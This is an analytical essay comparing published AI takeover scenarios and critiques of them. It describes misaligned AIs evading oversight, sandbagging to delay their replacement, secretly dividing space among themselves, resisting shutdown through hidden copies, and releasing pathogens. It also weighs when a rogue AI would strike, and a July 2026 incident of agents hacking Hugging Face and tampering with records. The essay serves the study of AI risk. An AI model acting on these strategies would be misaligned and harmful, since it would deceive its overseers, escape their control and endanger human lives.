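Oddly, the weaker side gets the larger share. An AI that values every star equally and has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war should accept anything above a tenth of space. Elara-3 would probably win, and would demand about nine tenths if it reasoned the same way, but it shares people's aversion to risk, and a war would kill huge numbers of people. It therefore prefers a guaranteed quarter to a gamble for the whole. Both sides could have accepted any split between those limits, and the side that feared war less got the better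 deal. Agent-4 and Deep-2 then divide their share two to one in favour of Deep-2, which has more chips and the trust of a much stronger government.

They also have to show that their threat is real. A reader pointed out that revealing their weapons would undermine their efforts to hide them. Steven replied that they planned to attack at once if Elara-3 refused, leaving it little time to use what it had learned.

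The deal is harder to keep than to make, because Elara-3 might soon become strong enough to crush the other two AIs, and mutual need would no longer protect them. The three therefore design Consensus-1, a more powerful AI that will enforce the agreement on all of them. Steven borrowed this solution from *AI 2027* after trying one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations. He couldn't tell whether those endings failed because of something about the world or his lack of imagination.

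In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, have different goals but a common interest in not fighting each other. They agree to cooperate in early 2028, and in 2029 they persuade both governments to replace the two AIs with a successor they designed together. People think the successor will serve both countries, but it serves the two AIs. No aligned AI takes part in this bargain, so neither party asks for anything on behalf of people. In the later story, Elara-3 does, and the White House knows about the secret terms, though the public and most other governments don't.

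Kokotajlo and colleagues explain how the replacement could work without trust. Both sides gradually move their chips to the successor. If one side cheats when the move is 30 per cent complete, it must fight everything its rival has, plus the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that now enforces the treaty. Cheating becomes more dangerous with each step. But the first steps offer little protection, so the two sides must begin with roughly balanced forces or some other reason to hold back.

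In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that the two AIs could reach such a deal. If Agent-5 is much more capable, DeepCent-2 can't tell whether the proposed successor would secretly serve Agent-5 alone. Gatlen compares this to the used-car market, where sellers know about defects that buyers can't see. The capability gap in *AI 2027* is wide, since DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, while Agent-5 is far beyond human genius by mid-year. Staged replacement penalizes a side that breaks the agreed procedure, but it doesn't protect a side that has agreed to a bad successor.

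The AIs would also have to combine two sets of values, which may be too tangled up with the rest of a neural network to extract cleanly. Gatlen guesses there is about a 90 per cent chance that doing this accurately for Agent-5 would take more than a year. *AI 2027* leaves more than a year between the first agreement and the replacement, which may be enough for AIs that do a century's thinking in six months. If the AIs already know how to give an AI whatever goals they like, as the story assumes, they could also write a treaty into the successor's goals without copying either parent's mind.

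Gatlen suggests a cruder contract that needs no successor. Suppose that in a fight Agent-5 would have a 40 per cent chance of winning and DeepCent-2 a 10 per cent chance, and that otherwise they would destroy each other. They could instead draw lots, with an 80 per cent chance that Agent-5 survives and a 20 per cent chance that DeepCent-2 does, which would double each one's chances. But the loser would have to let itself be deleted, and Gatlen admits that no stronger party exists to enforce this.

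Gatlen doubts that Agent-4 would trust even its own successor. Agent-4 has about a month to design Agent-5, and Gatlen gives it a 7 per cent chance of aligning Agent-5 to itself well enough in that time, and a 21 per cent chance of thinking it had. If it wasn't sure, it might secretly work below its ability to delay its replacement, which would also give people more time. These are guesses, but any AI in these stories that hasn't solved alignment would have the same difficulty aligning a successor as its makers had aligning it, and an alliance with a rival would be even riskier.

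### Who does the negotiating

In December, Agent-4 and Deep-2 contact Elara-3 without human monitoring, and the AIs agree on terms. Elara-3 then reports to the White House. Other governments hear only of a treaty to limit AI.

One reader thought the story overestimated how willing governments would be to give up their negotiating power. Steven didn't address this point in his reply, but he told someone else that he expected countries to sign because they would otherwise end up powerless or at war, and because several AIs with superhuman powers of persuasion would all be urging them to accept. This is a more convincing explanation of why a government might sign a treaty than of why it would let AIs draft one.

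The story's better explanation is that leaders get used to taking an AI's advice. Elara-3 gives the Americans good advice, so they reasonably rely on it more and more. Agent-4 gives its hosts advice that subtly works against them, and they can't easily tell it from good advice. Another reader thought the American oversight committee would eventually be unable to check an AI's decisions and could only approve them. Leaders in the story keep the formal power to refuse, as they do in *AI 2027*, where Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions in 2028 but almost always gets it.

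People sometimes use their power to refuse an AI. The White House shut Agent-4 down despite the risk of losing to China, and DeepCent froze it although Chinese experts leaned towards trusting it. Both decisions came while people could still do without the AI. By December, with war threatening and every alternative looking worse, refusing has become much harder.

### Whether several leading companies make people safer

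Steven expects that a close race between companies would make all of them more reluctant to slow down. He gave this little weight in the story because OpenBrain already spends so little on alignment in *AI 2027* that competition could hardly make it much more careless. Competition also pushes companies to sell powerful models sooner, which he thinks helps because the public and the government see what AI can do before the most dangerous models exist.

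A race also produces a greater variety of AIs. If each company has a 20 per cent chance of building an aligned AI, going from one company to three raises the chance of at least one aligned AI from 20 to 49 per cent, and the chance of at least one misaligned AI from 80 to 99 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the companies succeed or fail independently. In practice they use similar methods, so they may well all make the same mistake.

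More companies therefore make people safer only if an aligned AI can hold off the misaligned ones. An aligned AI can argue its case honestly, and people who recognise that it is aligned will give it chips. But it has to obey laws and ask permission, while Agent-4 can back criminals to create work for itself. If attacking is easier than defending in even one important field, such as biology, a misaligned AI can concentrate on that field.

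Gatlen thinks several American companies would stay in the race, because they can study one another's products and hire one another's staff, and the government would hesitate to anger the powerful people behind them. He also finds it inconsistent that *AI 2027* keeps the Chinese company DeepCent close behind OpenBrain while OpenBrain's American rivals disappear from the story. The story partly explains the difference, since DeepCent steals a model and the Chinese state pools the country's researchers and much of its computing power. Alexander answers that a fast takeoff turns even a small lead into a large gap in ability.

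That is a problem for Steven's story too, and his plot reflects it. Elaris keeps falling further behind OpenBrain until the president shuts down Agent-4 and uses emergency powers to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. Competition alone would not have saved anyone, but Elaris gave the government another good model to use, which made it easier to give up the best one.

It also mattered that Elara-3 was mostly aligned. Steven says he wrote it that way partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than most of his colleagues, and one reader doubted that Elara-3 would have turned out so well. Steven thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would still have found the fields where attack beats defence and taken over if they had had more time before Elara-3 overtook them.

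## The decisive move: war, disease, robots or dependence

An AI that has escaped and found allies still runs on chips that people power, cool and repair. If it attacks people before machines can do that work, it may lose its electricity even if it wins. Waiting gives people more time to catch it or replace it with a newer model. Clymer's U3 attacks early, while the AI in *AI 2027* waits until it no longer needs people.

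### The price of striking early

To succeed, an AI has to avoid being discovered or replaced before it acts, defeat people, and keep its hardware running afterwards. To use invented numbers, an early strike might have a 50 per cent chance of defeating people but, with few robots around, only a 20 per cent chance of keeping the hardware running, so it would succeed 10 per cent of the time. If the AI waits 30 months for a robot workforce, both chances might rise to 95 per cent, giving it a 90 per cent chance of doing both. But if people have a 3 per cent chance each month of discovering or replacing it, it has only a 40 per cent chance of lasting that long, so its overall chance is 36 per cent. On these numbers, waiting is better unless the monthly risk is above about 7 per cent.

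So U3 need not be more reckless than the AI in *AI 2027*. It may just expect people to replace it sooner.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out how much the classic arguments about AI risk rely on AI being able to take over very easily, by many different paths. An AI in that position has little need to weigh alternatives. If takeover is hard, it has to compare the risk of attempting it with what it would get by doing what people ask or by making a deal. In the AI Futures Project story, Agent-4 makes this comparison when it estimates its chance of winning at 10 per cent and offers to share outer space instead.

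The difficulty of an early strike depends partly on how soon each shortage would cause problems. A datacentre cut off from the grid stops within days, when its backup generators run out of fuel. Pumps, fans and power supplies break over the following months. New chips are less urgent. If 5 per cent of chips failed each year (another invented figure), about 60 per cent would still work after ten years without replacements. An early striker therefore needs electricity and repairs almost at once, but can manage without its own chip factory at first.

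An AI could get by on little electricity. AI 2027 puts the peak power draw of the world's AI at 38 gigawatts in 2026. Keeping 1 per cent of that running would take 380 megawatts, about the output of one medium-sized power station. But a gas-fired station also needs wells, pipelines and a crew, so even this much would require a lot of human work. Solar panels with batteries would require less, if someone had already installed them.

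### War first, then disease

U3 stirs up a war between the United States and China before it releases its pathogens, and by then its industrial bases and vaccinated recruits are ready. The war would help U3 hide, because each government would suspect the other and the agencies that might notice odd purchases or missing computing power would be busy. But a war could also destroy what U3 needs. In *AI 2027*, Taiwan's TSMC still makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips in August 2027, and a war would endanger its factories. A nuclear exchange could also destroy the datacentres and the grid. U3 has to start a war large enough to occupy two governments and then keep it from growing, without revealing its role. Nobody can count on steering a war that precisely, however well they understand the people fighting it. In the AI Futures Project story, an Iranian attack on an American-owned datacentre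 seems likely to set off a wider war but does not.

Disease fits U3's needs better, because it harms people but leaves buildings and machines intact. Morgan S (2026), in *Attack graphs for AI takeover*, reaches a similar plot by another method. Morgan S borrows a tool from cybersecurity, a map of the stepping stones an attacker could use and how they connect, rather than telling one story. The AI starts with a small unmonitored deployment inside its company. From there it could get money, more computing power, unpublished research and hidden access to infrastructure, mostly at little risk of detection. A wildly superintelligent AI might then win by inventing technology that people can't foresee. Morgan S guesses that a less capable one would use disease, and thinks the risk that human helpers would expose it is hard to quantify.

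That map ends with the weapon and doesn't cover who would run the power stations afterwards, which is the harder half of the problem for an AI without robots. Clymer does address this by having U3's recruits do the work. U3 therefore still depends on human workers after it has defeated humanity, although there are far fewer of them and it has picked them itself.

Could so few people keep it going? They would inherit an enormous stock of chips, solar panels, spare parts and other goods made for billions of people, so they would not have to rebuild whole supply chains for some years. But the stock would run out, and many of today's robots would fail much sooner than that without the industry that makes their parts. U3 would have to turn a few bases into an economy that could make everything it needed. Its intelligence would help a lot with designing that economy, but much less with the digging,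 carrying and welding. U3 defeating the survivors within about six months, as it does in Clymer's story, is more plausible than U3 having a working chip industry soon afterwards.

Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses disease for almost the opposite purpose, because it needs its victims alive and desperate for a cure. This avoids the sudden loss of workers, but Sable must then remain the only plausible source of help.

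### A robot workforce that people build themselves

The AI in *AI 2027* keeps its aims secret but has little need to hide its factories, because Agent-5 directs their construction with official support. People supply the land, money and first machines.

AI 2027 has the military adopt AI slowly at first. Late in 2026 the US Department of Defense begins buying more help from OpenBrain with cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the process. In August 2027 the president is still wondering whether it is safe to connect AI to military command networks. A small group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for datacentres. Agent-5 never has to break that system, because it remains so useful that nobody wants to shut it down.

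By 2030 the successor, Consensus-1, has built so much that people are in its way. *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) highlights its plan for "tiling the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels". Consensus-1 also eventually uses disease, but because machines already do the work, it has nothing to salvage and no recruits to look after.

The waiting route avoids a hard physical problem, but it requires the AI to keep people's trust for more than two years while its robots become visible everywhere, unemployment rises and each new model gives people a chance to choose differently. One convincing piece of evidence about its aims could end the plan before the robots can defend themselves.

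### Through the company, or through an army's own weapons

Two versions that circulated in 2026 start from things people built for other reasons. The first is Ajeya Cotra's. After helping to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, she wrote that the attack felt more than halfway to a full takeover, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier. She expected that in another six months AI agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside their own company.

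Such a swarm could recruit newer and more capable models, try to make sure they served it, and weaken the monitoring that might expose it. As the company handed over more work, the swarm could come to control the company's operations and the development of all later models. If governments and militaries fully depended on those models by then, the swarm could seize hard power. Cotra's six months apply only to the first of these steps, and she gave no date for the last.

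The July attack supports the early steps much better than the late ones. It showed that agents could cooperate on a large scale and work on tampering with their own records. It gave no evidence about how far an army would come to depend on AI, which Cotra covers in one sentence. Her version also requires people at the company to keep buying chips for a swarm they don't know about, which is plausible because they would be buying them anyway.

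The second version is about weapons. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, treats the LessWrong post "Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over" as a summary of the field. Steckler writes that in the most common form of the story, AI takes over drones and other systems that the military has built and put under AI control.

An AI in that position would not need to be especially clever. Morgan S distinguishes an AI's mental abilities from its physical starting point, and thinks an AI in charge of a large robot army would have to do little more than disable its off switch. An AI confined to a closely guarded datacentre would need far more ability to take over. Testing a model's intelligence therefore cannot show on its own when takeover becomes possible, because that also depends on what people connect the model to.

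| Route | Factories | Energy and supply chains | Secrecy | How people fail to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer: war and disease | Industrial bases are ready before the attack | Stocks last until the bases can make what U3 needs | U3 hides the weapon, the bases and its part in the war | Governments blame each other until it is too late |
| *AI 2027*: robot economy | People pay for robot factories | Machines can run the power grid, the mines and the chip plants by 2030 | The AI hides only its aims | Officials keep approving the build-up |
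| Cotra: through the AI company | The swarm needs none of its own at first | The company keeps supplying chips and power | The swarm stays hidden from the company's monitoring | The company hands over its research, and governments come to depend on its models |
| An army's own weapons | Armies build autonomous weapons in large numbers | Machines can refuel, rearm and repair the weapons | The AI hides its aims until it controls them | Armies connect general AI to weapons without a reliable off switch |

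### Whether armies would hand over control

Steckler, a former US military company commander, takes the recent hacking by AI agents seriously but doubts that it foreshadows a rogue AI overthrowing governments by force. For that to happen, the AI would have to want to do it and be able to defeat or deter armed forces, and people would have to be careless enough to let it. The AI could seize existing weapons or build its own. It could also use persuasion, blackmail or control of something as dangerous as the American nuclear arsenal to get leaders to order their forces to stand down.

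The size of the US military is one obstacle. It has over two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, and thousands of aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces. Most of this equipment is under physical guard, needs human operators and isn't connected to the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. A swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

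Most of the drones that armies call "AI-enabled" still have human pilots and use narrow AI, which does one job. Somebody has to switch on the small ones by hand, and crews launch larger ones from catapults. Before an AI could take over the US military, the military would have to replace much of its equipment with technology that does not yet exist, and it replaces equipment slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, 30 years after machine guns had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019.

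Steckler grants that an AI might get past any one of these obstacles, but thinks together they make the worst outcomes improbable, especially since the world would be growing more alert. Another worry is practical: security officials are likely to dismiss dramatic takeover stories, whereas poorly controlled AI in weapons is already dangerous. Many of the remedies would help against both takeover and unsafe weapons.

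Multiplying the chances of getting past each obstacle gives the chance that a single route succeeds, but an AI needs only one route to work. If each of Steckler's three routes had five obstacles, and the AI had an even chance of getting past each one, any one route would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 9 per cent. They are not independent, because every route fails if the AI is caught early or never wants power, so the true total would be between the two. The takeover would still be improbable, but a difference between 3 and 9 per cent matters a great deal when the outcome is this bad.

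The helicopters are good evidence against a takeover by hacking but much weaker evidence against the other plots. U3 attacks the people who fly and repair them. Agent-5 works through the officials who give the orders, and a general who has got used to its advice can give it a lot of influence without connecting any helicopters to a network.

Armies may change quickly if they feel they have to. The cavalry kept its horses mostly in peacetime, but during the Second World War, American factories built about 300,000 military aircraft between 1940 and 1945. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, said in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that he thinks war is slowly approaching a point where events move faster than people can follow. He thinks competition might force militaries to hand control to machines, but he expects the shift to take decades.

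Militaries have long let machines make the final decision to fire when people are too slow, which is a small part of the killer-robot plot. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes the Phalanx, a large gun on warships. If too many missiles are coming in, an operator can switch on an algorithm that picks the targets and fires. Some missiles search for an enemy radar after launch and destroy it without further human supervision. But the Phalanx's algorithm can't conspire, because it only shoots at things that approach the ship. The killer-robot plot requires armies to put general-purpose AI in charge of many weapons at once, which is a much larger step than adding more automation of this kind.

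If Scharre is right that this would take decades, the plot doesn't fit a story that ends in 2030. It could still happen later, or in a smaller country with more reason to hurry. All of Steckler's examples come from the American military, but in the AI Futures Project story, frightened governments elsewhere let Agent-4 control the targeting of their drones.

*AI 2027* agrees with Steckler about procurement in 2026. They disagree about what happens after superintelligence arrives, when Agent-5 advises the people who run procurement. A very good adviser could speed up contracts, designs and training plans. It could do less about the years it takes to build ships and aircraft, or about a sergeant who keeps the keys to the armoury.

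### Whether the physical world is too slow

Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that machines could become better than the best humans at almost everything, but doubts the usual next step in the argument, that they could then kill everyone. Takeover stories devote tens of thousands of words to how a superintelligence becomes misaligned, then cover humanity's extinction in two or three vague paragraphs. To a physicist, whether and how a machine could cause that extinction is the most important part.

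Kaveh thinks the writers treat the physical world like a computer to hack. They assume that a superintelligence could duplicate the world's supply chains overnight, or prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without anyone noticing. You can be sure that a much stronger chess player will beat you without knowing which moves they will make, but that confidence is less justified in the physical world, where materials take time to move and many events are unpredictable. Kaveh considers extinction within the decade, or in the foreseeable future, highly unrealistic, but isn't arguing for faster AI development.

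The complaint about proportions is fair, since the killing gets far less detail than the training. Kokotajlo and colleagues also use the chess comparison, but for a different purpose. They say that guessing the strategy of an AI smarter than its makers is like predicting the moves of a much better player, and warn that their uncertainty grows from that point on.

The objection about secret preparations applies most strongly to Clymer's plot. U3 has to get its weapon into 30 cities, stock its bases and manage its recruits before anyone works out what is going on. Greater intelligence could help it avoid many mistakes, but couldn't prevent a customs inspection or a recruit's argument with a neighbour.

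*AI 2027* is less open to this objection, because its AI takes over existing supply chains, with permission, over more than two years. Whether that is long enough depends on how many robots the AI needs. The world's car industry makes about 90 million vehicles a year. If a tenth of that capacity switched to robots, making one in place of each vehicle, it would produce nine million a year, or more than 20 million in two and a half years. At that rate, making a billion robots would take more than a century.

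An AI that meant to keep eight billion people fed and housed might well need a billion robots. One that wanted only to run its own datacentres, mines and factories might need just tens of millions, or even fewer. An AI indifferent to people would therefore have a much smaller task, and an outcome in which humans go extinct could require fewer robots than one in which everyone is supported in comfort.

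The car-factory figure is generous, though, because it excludes the months needed to convert the factories and depends on robots being able to do skilled work in places nobody designed for them. Thinking faster doesn't help much with such delays. If a project needs six months of planning and four months of shipping and building, an AI that thinks fifty times as fast still needs just over four months to finish it.

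*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* addresses the same problem. It describes a scenario in which an AI takes over one country and rules through human puppets. The AI would have to build its robots quickly and, at first, secretly, because it would be most vulnerable to foreign strikes during this period. Some of the robots would probably be humanoid, so that they could operate existing machines and the AI would have less to build. But the time spent building would give other AIs a chance to take over other countries. Outside strikes are also a danger in *AI 2027*, where the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese datacentres as early as August 2027. In that story, the AIs remove much of the danger by making a deal with each other.

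Some arguments for takeover don't rely on a superintelligence that could easily overcome logistical problems. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs with roughly human abilities could still come to outnumber people and have more resources, and could win if they coordinated against humanity. This avoids the assumption that most bothers Kaveh, but only for intellectual work. A hundred million copies of a model could do an enormous amount of research, but they could outnumber people in factories or on a battlefield only after somebody had built the robots.

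Physical friction is a good reason to doubt that a large robot buildup will happen by 2030, but a poor reason to think it will never happen. Going from 10,000 robots to 10 million takes ten doublings. If each doubling took three months, the buildup would take two and a half years, which is about what *AI 2027* allows. If each took a year, it would take ten years. Slower growth would give people more time to notice and respond, but it would continue unless they used that time to stop it.

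### Whether dependence makes a fight unnecessary

Steckler's and Kaveh's objections are mostly about force, which an AI might never have to use. The usual reassurance is that people can switch off an AI they are unhappy with. *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (Gyges, 2026) points out that today's AI constantly needs electricity, hardware and maintenance from humans, and that leaving agents running costs millions of dollars. On this view, the remaining problem is supervision, of the kind that airlines, banks and pharmacies deal with all the time.

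People could unplug the AI of 2026, and the takeover stories mostly agree. In the AI Futures Project story, people do switch Agent-4 off, and it survives only through copies elsewhere. But someone has to be willing to accept the losses from unplugging an AI, and those losses could grow.

In another essay on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Developers already rely on AI to find and patch software flaws fast enough. Auditors may need it to catch AI-assisted fraud, and everyone may need it to filter very persuasive propaganda. A bank that switched off its AI would be helpless against criminals who had kept theirs. Each user therefore has a good reason to keep using AI, even if everyone would be safer had nobody started.

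An army could become dependent in this way even if its helicopters stayed offline, by using AI to repair its software, analyse its intelligence and order its spare parts. None of these uses would let an AI fire a missile, but losing them in a crisis could leave the army without intelligence and short of fuel. Steckler's inventory of equipment can't measure this kind of dependence. The army could measure it better by switching off its AI and seeing how long it could keep operating.

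Dependence doesn't automatically give a supplier control, however. Hospitals depend on electricity companies but aren't governed by them. To turn dependence into power, a supplier has to be able to threaten to stop, and to survive if it does. Before there is a robot workforce, people could live without AI, though with great difficulty, while AI could not last long without people, so people would have the advantage in an open confrontation. Cotra's swarm therefore has good reason to avoid one, and to keep people comfortable until the advantage shifts.

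The writer Gregory Stock thinks people and AI may never fight. Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* presents his argument that a superintelligence would have no need to get rid of people, because they are so useful to it and already bow to it. That could well hold while people run the power stations and build the chips. Their usefulness would protect them much less once robots do the same work more cheaply, which is when Consensus-1 attacks. After that, people would have to rely on the AI having some other reason to keep them.

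Gyges would start to worry about an AI that could supply itself with power and spare parts and had a fenced, guarded building to run in. Large datacentres already have most of these things, and people pay for them. An AI that its owners could not do without would not need to get its own supplies or building, because they would keep guarding the datacentre for it.

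## How the stories end

An AI that no longer needs people might still leave them alive. In some of these stories it kills everyone, while in others people end up with a treaty or a small share of the universe. The endings depend mainly on what each story assumes about how many resources it takes to keep people alive, whether anyone can still stop the AI, and whether the AI would prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble for everything.

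| Story | Who could still stop the AI at the end | What becomes of people |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern Branwen | Nobody | Clippy wipes them out |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Nobody | Consensus-1 kills them and keeps scans of their brains |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The committee it obeys | They live in a world that a small group controls |
| The Sable story | Nobody | They die as Earth becomes uninhabitable |
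| Clymer | Scattered survivors, for a few months | Many die, and U3 offers the rest terms of surrender |
| Mukobi | Perhaps DeepMind and the US government | The story stops before ALICE states its demands |
| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | Two superpowers working together | They live in two balanced half-worlds |
| AI Futures Project story | Elara-3 and the US government | They keep Earth and a quarter of space |

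### Why Consensus-1 kills people

People live well in the last months of *AI 2027*'s race ending. Most diseases have cures, poverty is gone, and almost everyone either goes through the motions of a job or lives on a luxurious basic income. They know the machines could overpower them, but they trust them more with each week that passes without an attack.

By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the special zones that governments created for it and much of the ocean. The AI Consensus-1 gets permission to build where people live, and it builds around them for about three months. Then it decides that people are too great an obstacle and kills nearly everyone, most of them within hours.

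In AI 2027, Agent-4 doesn't hate people, but it cares about their preferences about as much as most people care about those of insects. It built Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and Consensus-1 inherits the values of both Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart.

Kaveh complains that people who predict extinction assume a misaligned superintelligence would have thousands of reasons to cause it. *AI 2027* relies mainly on one reason, land, which matters only for a few years. In 2030 the robots' factories are still on Earth, where people occupy land the robots could use. By 2035 the robots have turned trillions of tons of planetary material into satellites around the Sun. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so leaving it alone would then deprive them of almost nothing.

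Even in 2030, sparing people may delay the robot economy's growth only modestly. If the economy doubles every year and people hold half the land it could use, sparing them means it reaches any given size about a year later. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept that delay, since it could expect to last for billions of years. The ending therefore assumes an AI that gives people almost no weight, which is a stronger assumption than misalignment alone. An AI could also kill people because it saw them as a threat, but the people in this story have already handed over their armies and could do little to harm it.

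The AI keeps something of humanity. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival. By 2035 there are also bioengineered creatures that resemble humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves. They sit in office-like surroundings, look at research results and excitedly approve of everything, which satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. An AI trained to please people might prefer creatures like these, which are easier to please and take fewer resources to keep, so the hope that it would want people around may be mistaken.

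Nobody in this ending has an AI that could protect them. In the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a critique by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, Kokotajlo responded to the suggestion that individuals should have loyal AI on their own machines. He said that in the race ending humanity never learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Academics or a minor company might work out how to align a human-level AI in 2028, but that would be too late, and Agent-5 might sabotage the work through regulation or distractions. Lifland thought it mattered more whether people in 2028 could tell if an AI was aligned. That seems right, since a loyal AI is of little use to people who can't distinguish it from Agent-5.

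### Surrender, and a call without an answer

Clymer's U3 has a use for some people and offers others a way to survive. Its weapons include a mould made of *mirror life*, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural organisms, so plants and animals have little defence against it. As civilisation collapses, the survivors face hunger as well as disease. U3 offers them vaccines and resistant crops if they surrender, and it easily outlasts those who refuse.

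The offer makes sense for U3 because it can easily supply vaccines and seeds, and it doesn't have to fight the groups that accept. Each group also has a strong reason to accept, whatever the others do, because if it refuses, it will go hungry while U3 waits. But a group that surrenders gives up most of its bargaining power. U3 can't take back a vaccine, but it could refuse to supply the next one. In the long run, the survivors are safe only if U3 finds them useful or can keep them alive with few enough resources.

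ALICE is in a weaker position when Mukobi's story ends because it still needs human suppliers. That gives it more reason to bargain than Consensus-1 has in 2030, and the president has more to offer ALICE than the starving survivors have to offer U3.

### A certain share or a risky whole

In the AI Futures Project story, Agent-4 and Deep-2 settle for a share of space because they have only a 10 per cent chance of winning a war. They care little about Earth and want as much of space as they can get, whereas Elara-3 wants above all to keep people alive.

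Invented values on a scale from 0 to 100 show why both sides prefer to settle. Suppose Elara-3 has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war against Agent-4 and Deep-2. Agent-4 and Deep-2 together give all 100 points to space, with each part worth the same, so war is worth 10 points to them and the deal, which gives them three quarters of space, is worth 75. Elara-3 gives 95 points to Earth with its people alive and 5 to space. War is worth at most 90 points to it, before it counts the dead, while the deal is worth 96.25 (95 for Earth and 1.25 for a quarter of space). It would even give up all of space to avoid the war, because Earth alone is worth 95.

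With these values, some split would suit both sides whatever their chances of winning a war. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 had an 80 per cent chance of winning, they would refuse three quarters of space but accept nine tenths. Elara-3 would agree, since war would now be worth only 20 points to it. A bargain therefore fails because one side doubts that the other will keep its word, or because both want the same thing, not because one side has poor odds. Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* wants the land that people live on, and nobody can make it keep a promise.

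The AI Futures Project gives two reasons why its misaligned AIs take risks that frighten people. The AIs know that survival alone won't help them for long, because the Americans will soon make them irrelevant. They also care much more than people do about the difference between one planet and whole galaxies. American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 persuades them that Agent-4 and Deep-2 do not fear retaliation as a human government would.

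### What the settlement costs

Deep-2 gets half of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get a quarter each. Consensus-1 can't enforce the agreement until it runs on most of the world's AI chips. Factories need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. Until then, governments have to enforce the public part of the agreement, an arms control treaty, by cruder methods.

At the start of 2028 they shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can use them for training. Only 13 per cent of the computing power had been serving outside customers, so people keep some access to AI. Companies ration that access, and the economy is in disarray. The United States also runs a huge surveillance effort to find out whether Agent-4 is building up biological weapons.

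Intelligence agencies hope that hidden datacentres hold less than 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. But even 5 per cent would be about half as much as is still running legally, since 90 per cent has been switched off, and the hidden datacentres' cables would be intact. The treaty could easily fail during these months, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 remain ready to attack if it does. Steven notes that the inspections work only because people had already invested in the technology.

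The treaty holds. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development has replaced the ban. Robots, a worldwide basic income and fusion power follow. Agent-4 and Deep-2 wait for their share of space, fairly sure that they have built the secret agreement into Consensus-1 correctly.

In this ending, the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes fall in later decades, and countries join a world government led by the United States. The fallen leaders learn too late that Agent-4 and Deep-2 had betrayed them. People settle the galaxies, but misaligned AIs keep most of the universe, and people can never use three quarters of what they might have had. By most standards, this is still far better than extinction.

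### Two half-worlds

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* ends with the two half-worlds expanding into the solar system together, under a treaty that a superintelligence oversees. It contrasts this balance with the American dominance in *AI 2027* and attributes the difference to the rogue AIs. The constant crises they cause keep governments willing to cooperate, and fear of Agent-4 makes the superpowers cooperate earlier and more sincerely.

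The second cause is easier to believe than the first. In April 2027, with about a million rogue AIs at large, 8 per cent of Americans call AI the country's most pressing problem, compared with 5 per cent in *AI 2027*. Since a year of crises has moved opinion by three percentage points, most of the pressure for a treaty would have to come later, from Agent-4's escape.

A balance between two fast-growing economies would also need constant enforcement. If one half of the world doubled its economy every 12 months and the other every 13, the first economy would be about 1.7 times as large as the second after ten years. The overseer would have to slow one side or move resources between them, and both would have to accept its decisions.

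The half-worlds also require that somebody solves alignment first and that people can check whether the overseer really serves the treaty. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, the overseer, Consensus-1, does not serve the treaty.

### Takeovers that could never work

The AIs in these stories mostly judge their own chances well. Agent-4 knows it has a 10 per cent chance, and Consensus-1 waits until it is sure. *Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) considers AIs that judge their chances badly. Such an AI could succeed at dangerous actions even if the plan behind them had no plausible chance of giving it power.

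The AI would need a tendency to seek power for its own sake, without first working out that power would help it achieve something else. It might pick this up from a character it learned to play from its training text, or from reinforcement learning that rewarded similar behaviour. It would also need uneven abilities. Models can become very good at tasks with easily checked results, such as hacking, while remaining poor at judging whether a step helps a larger plan.

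In an invented example, a model breaks into an electricity company because it thinks that controlling the grid will stop people from switching it off. The break-in works. Anyone who understood the whole situation could have predicted that the takeover would fail, but hospitals lose power before engineers regain control the next day.

Taylor expects this danger to arrive before that of a competent takeover. The usual story requires an AI with a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the AI is strong enough to take power whatever people do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that AIs below that level could also be dangerous. Taylor goes further, arguing that an AI doesn't even need a plausible chance of taking over to be dangerous, only one dangerous skill and a bad plan.

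The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 fit half of this description. They were far better at hacking than at understanding their situation, since the check they expected was probably never on. But their goal was a passing score, so the attack is little evidence that models seek power for its own sake.

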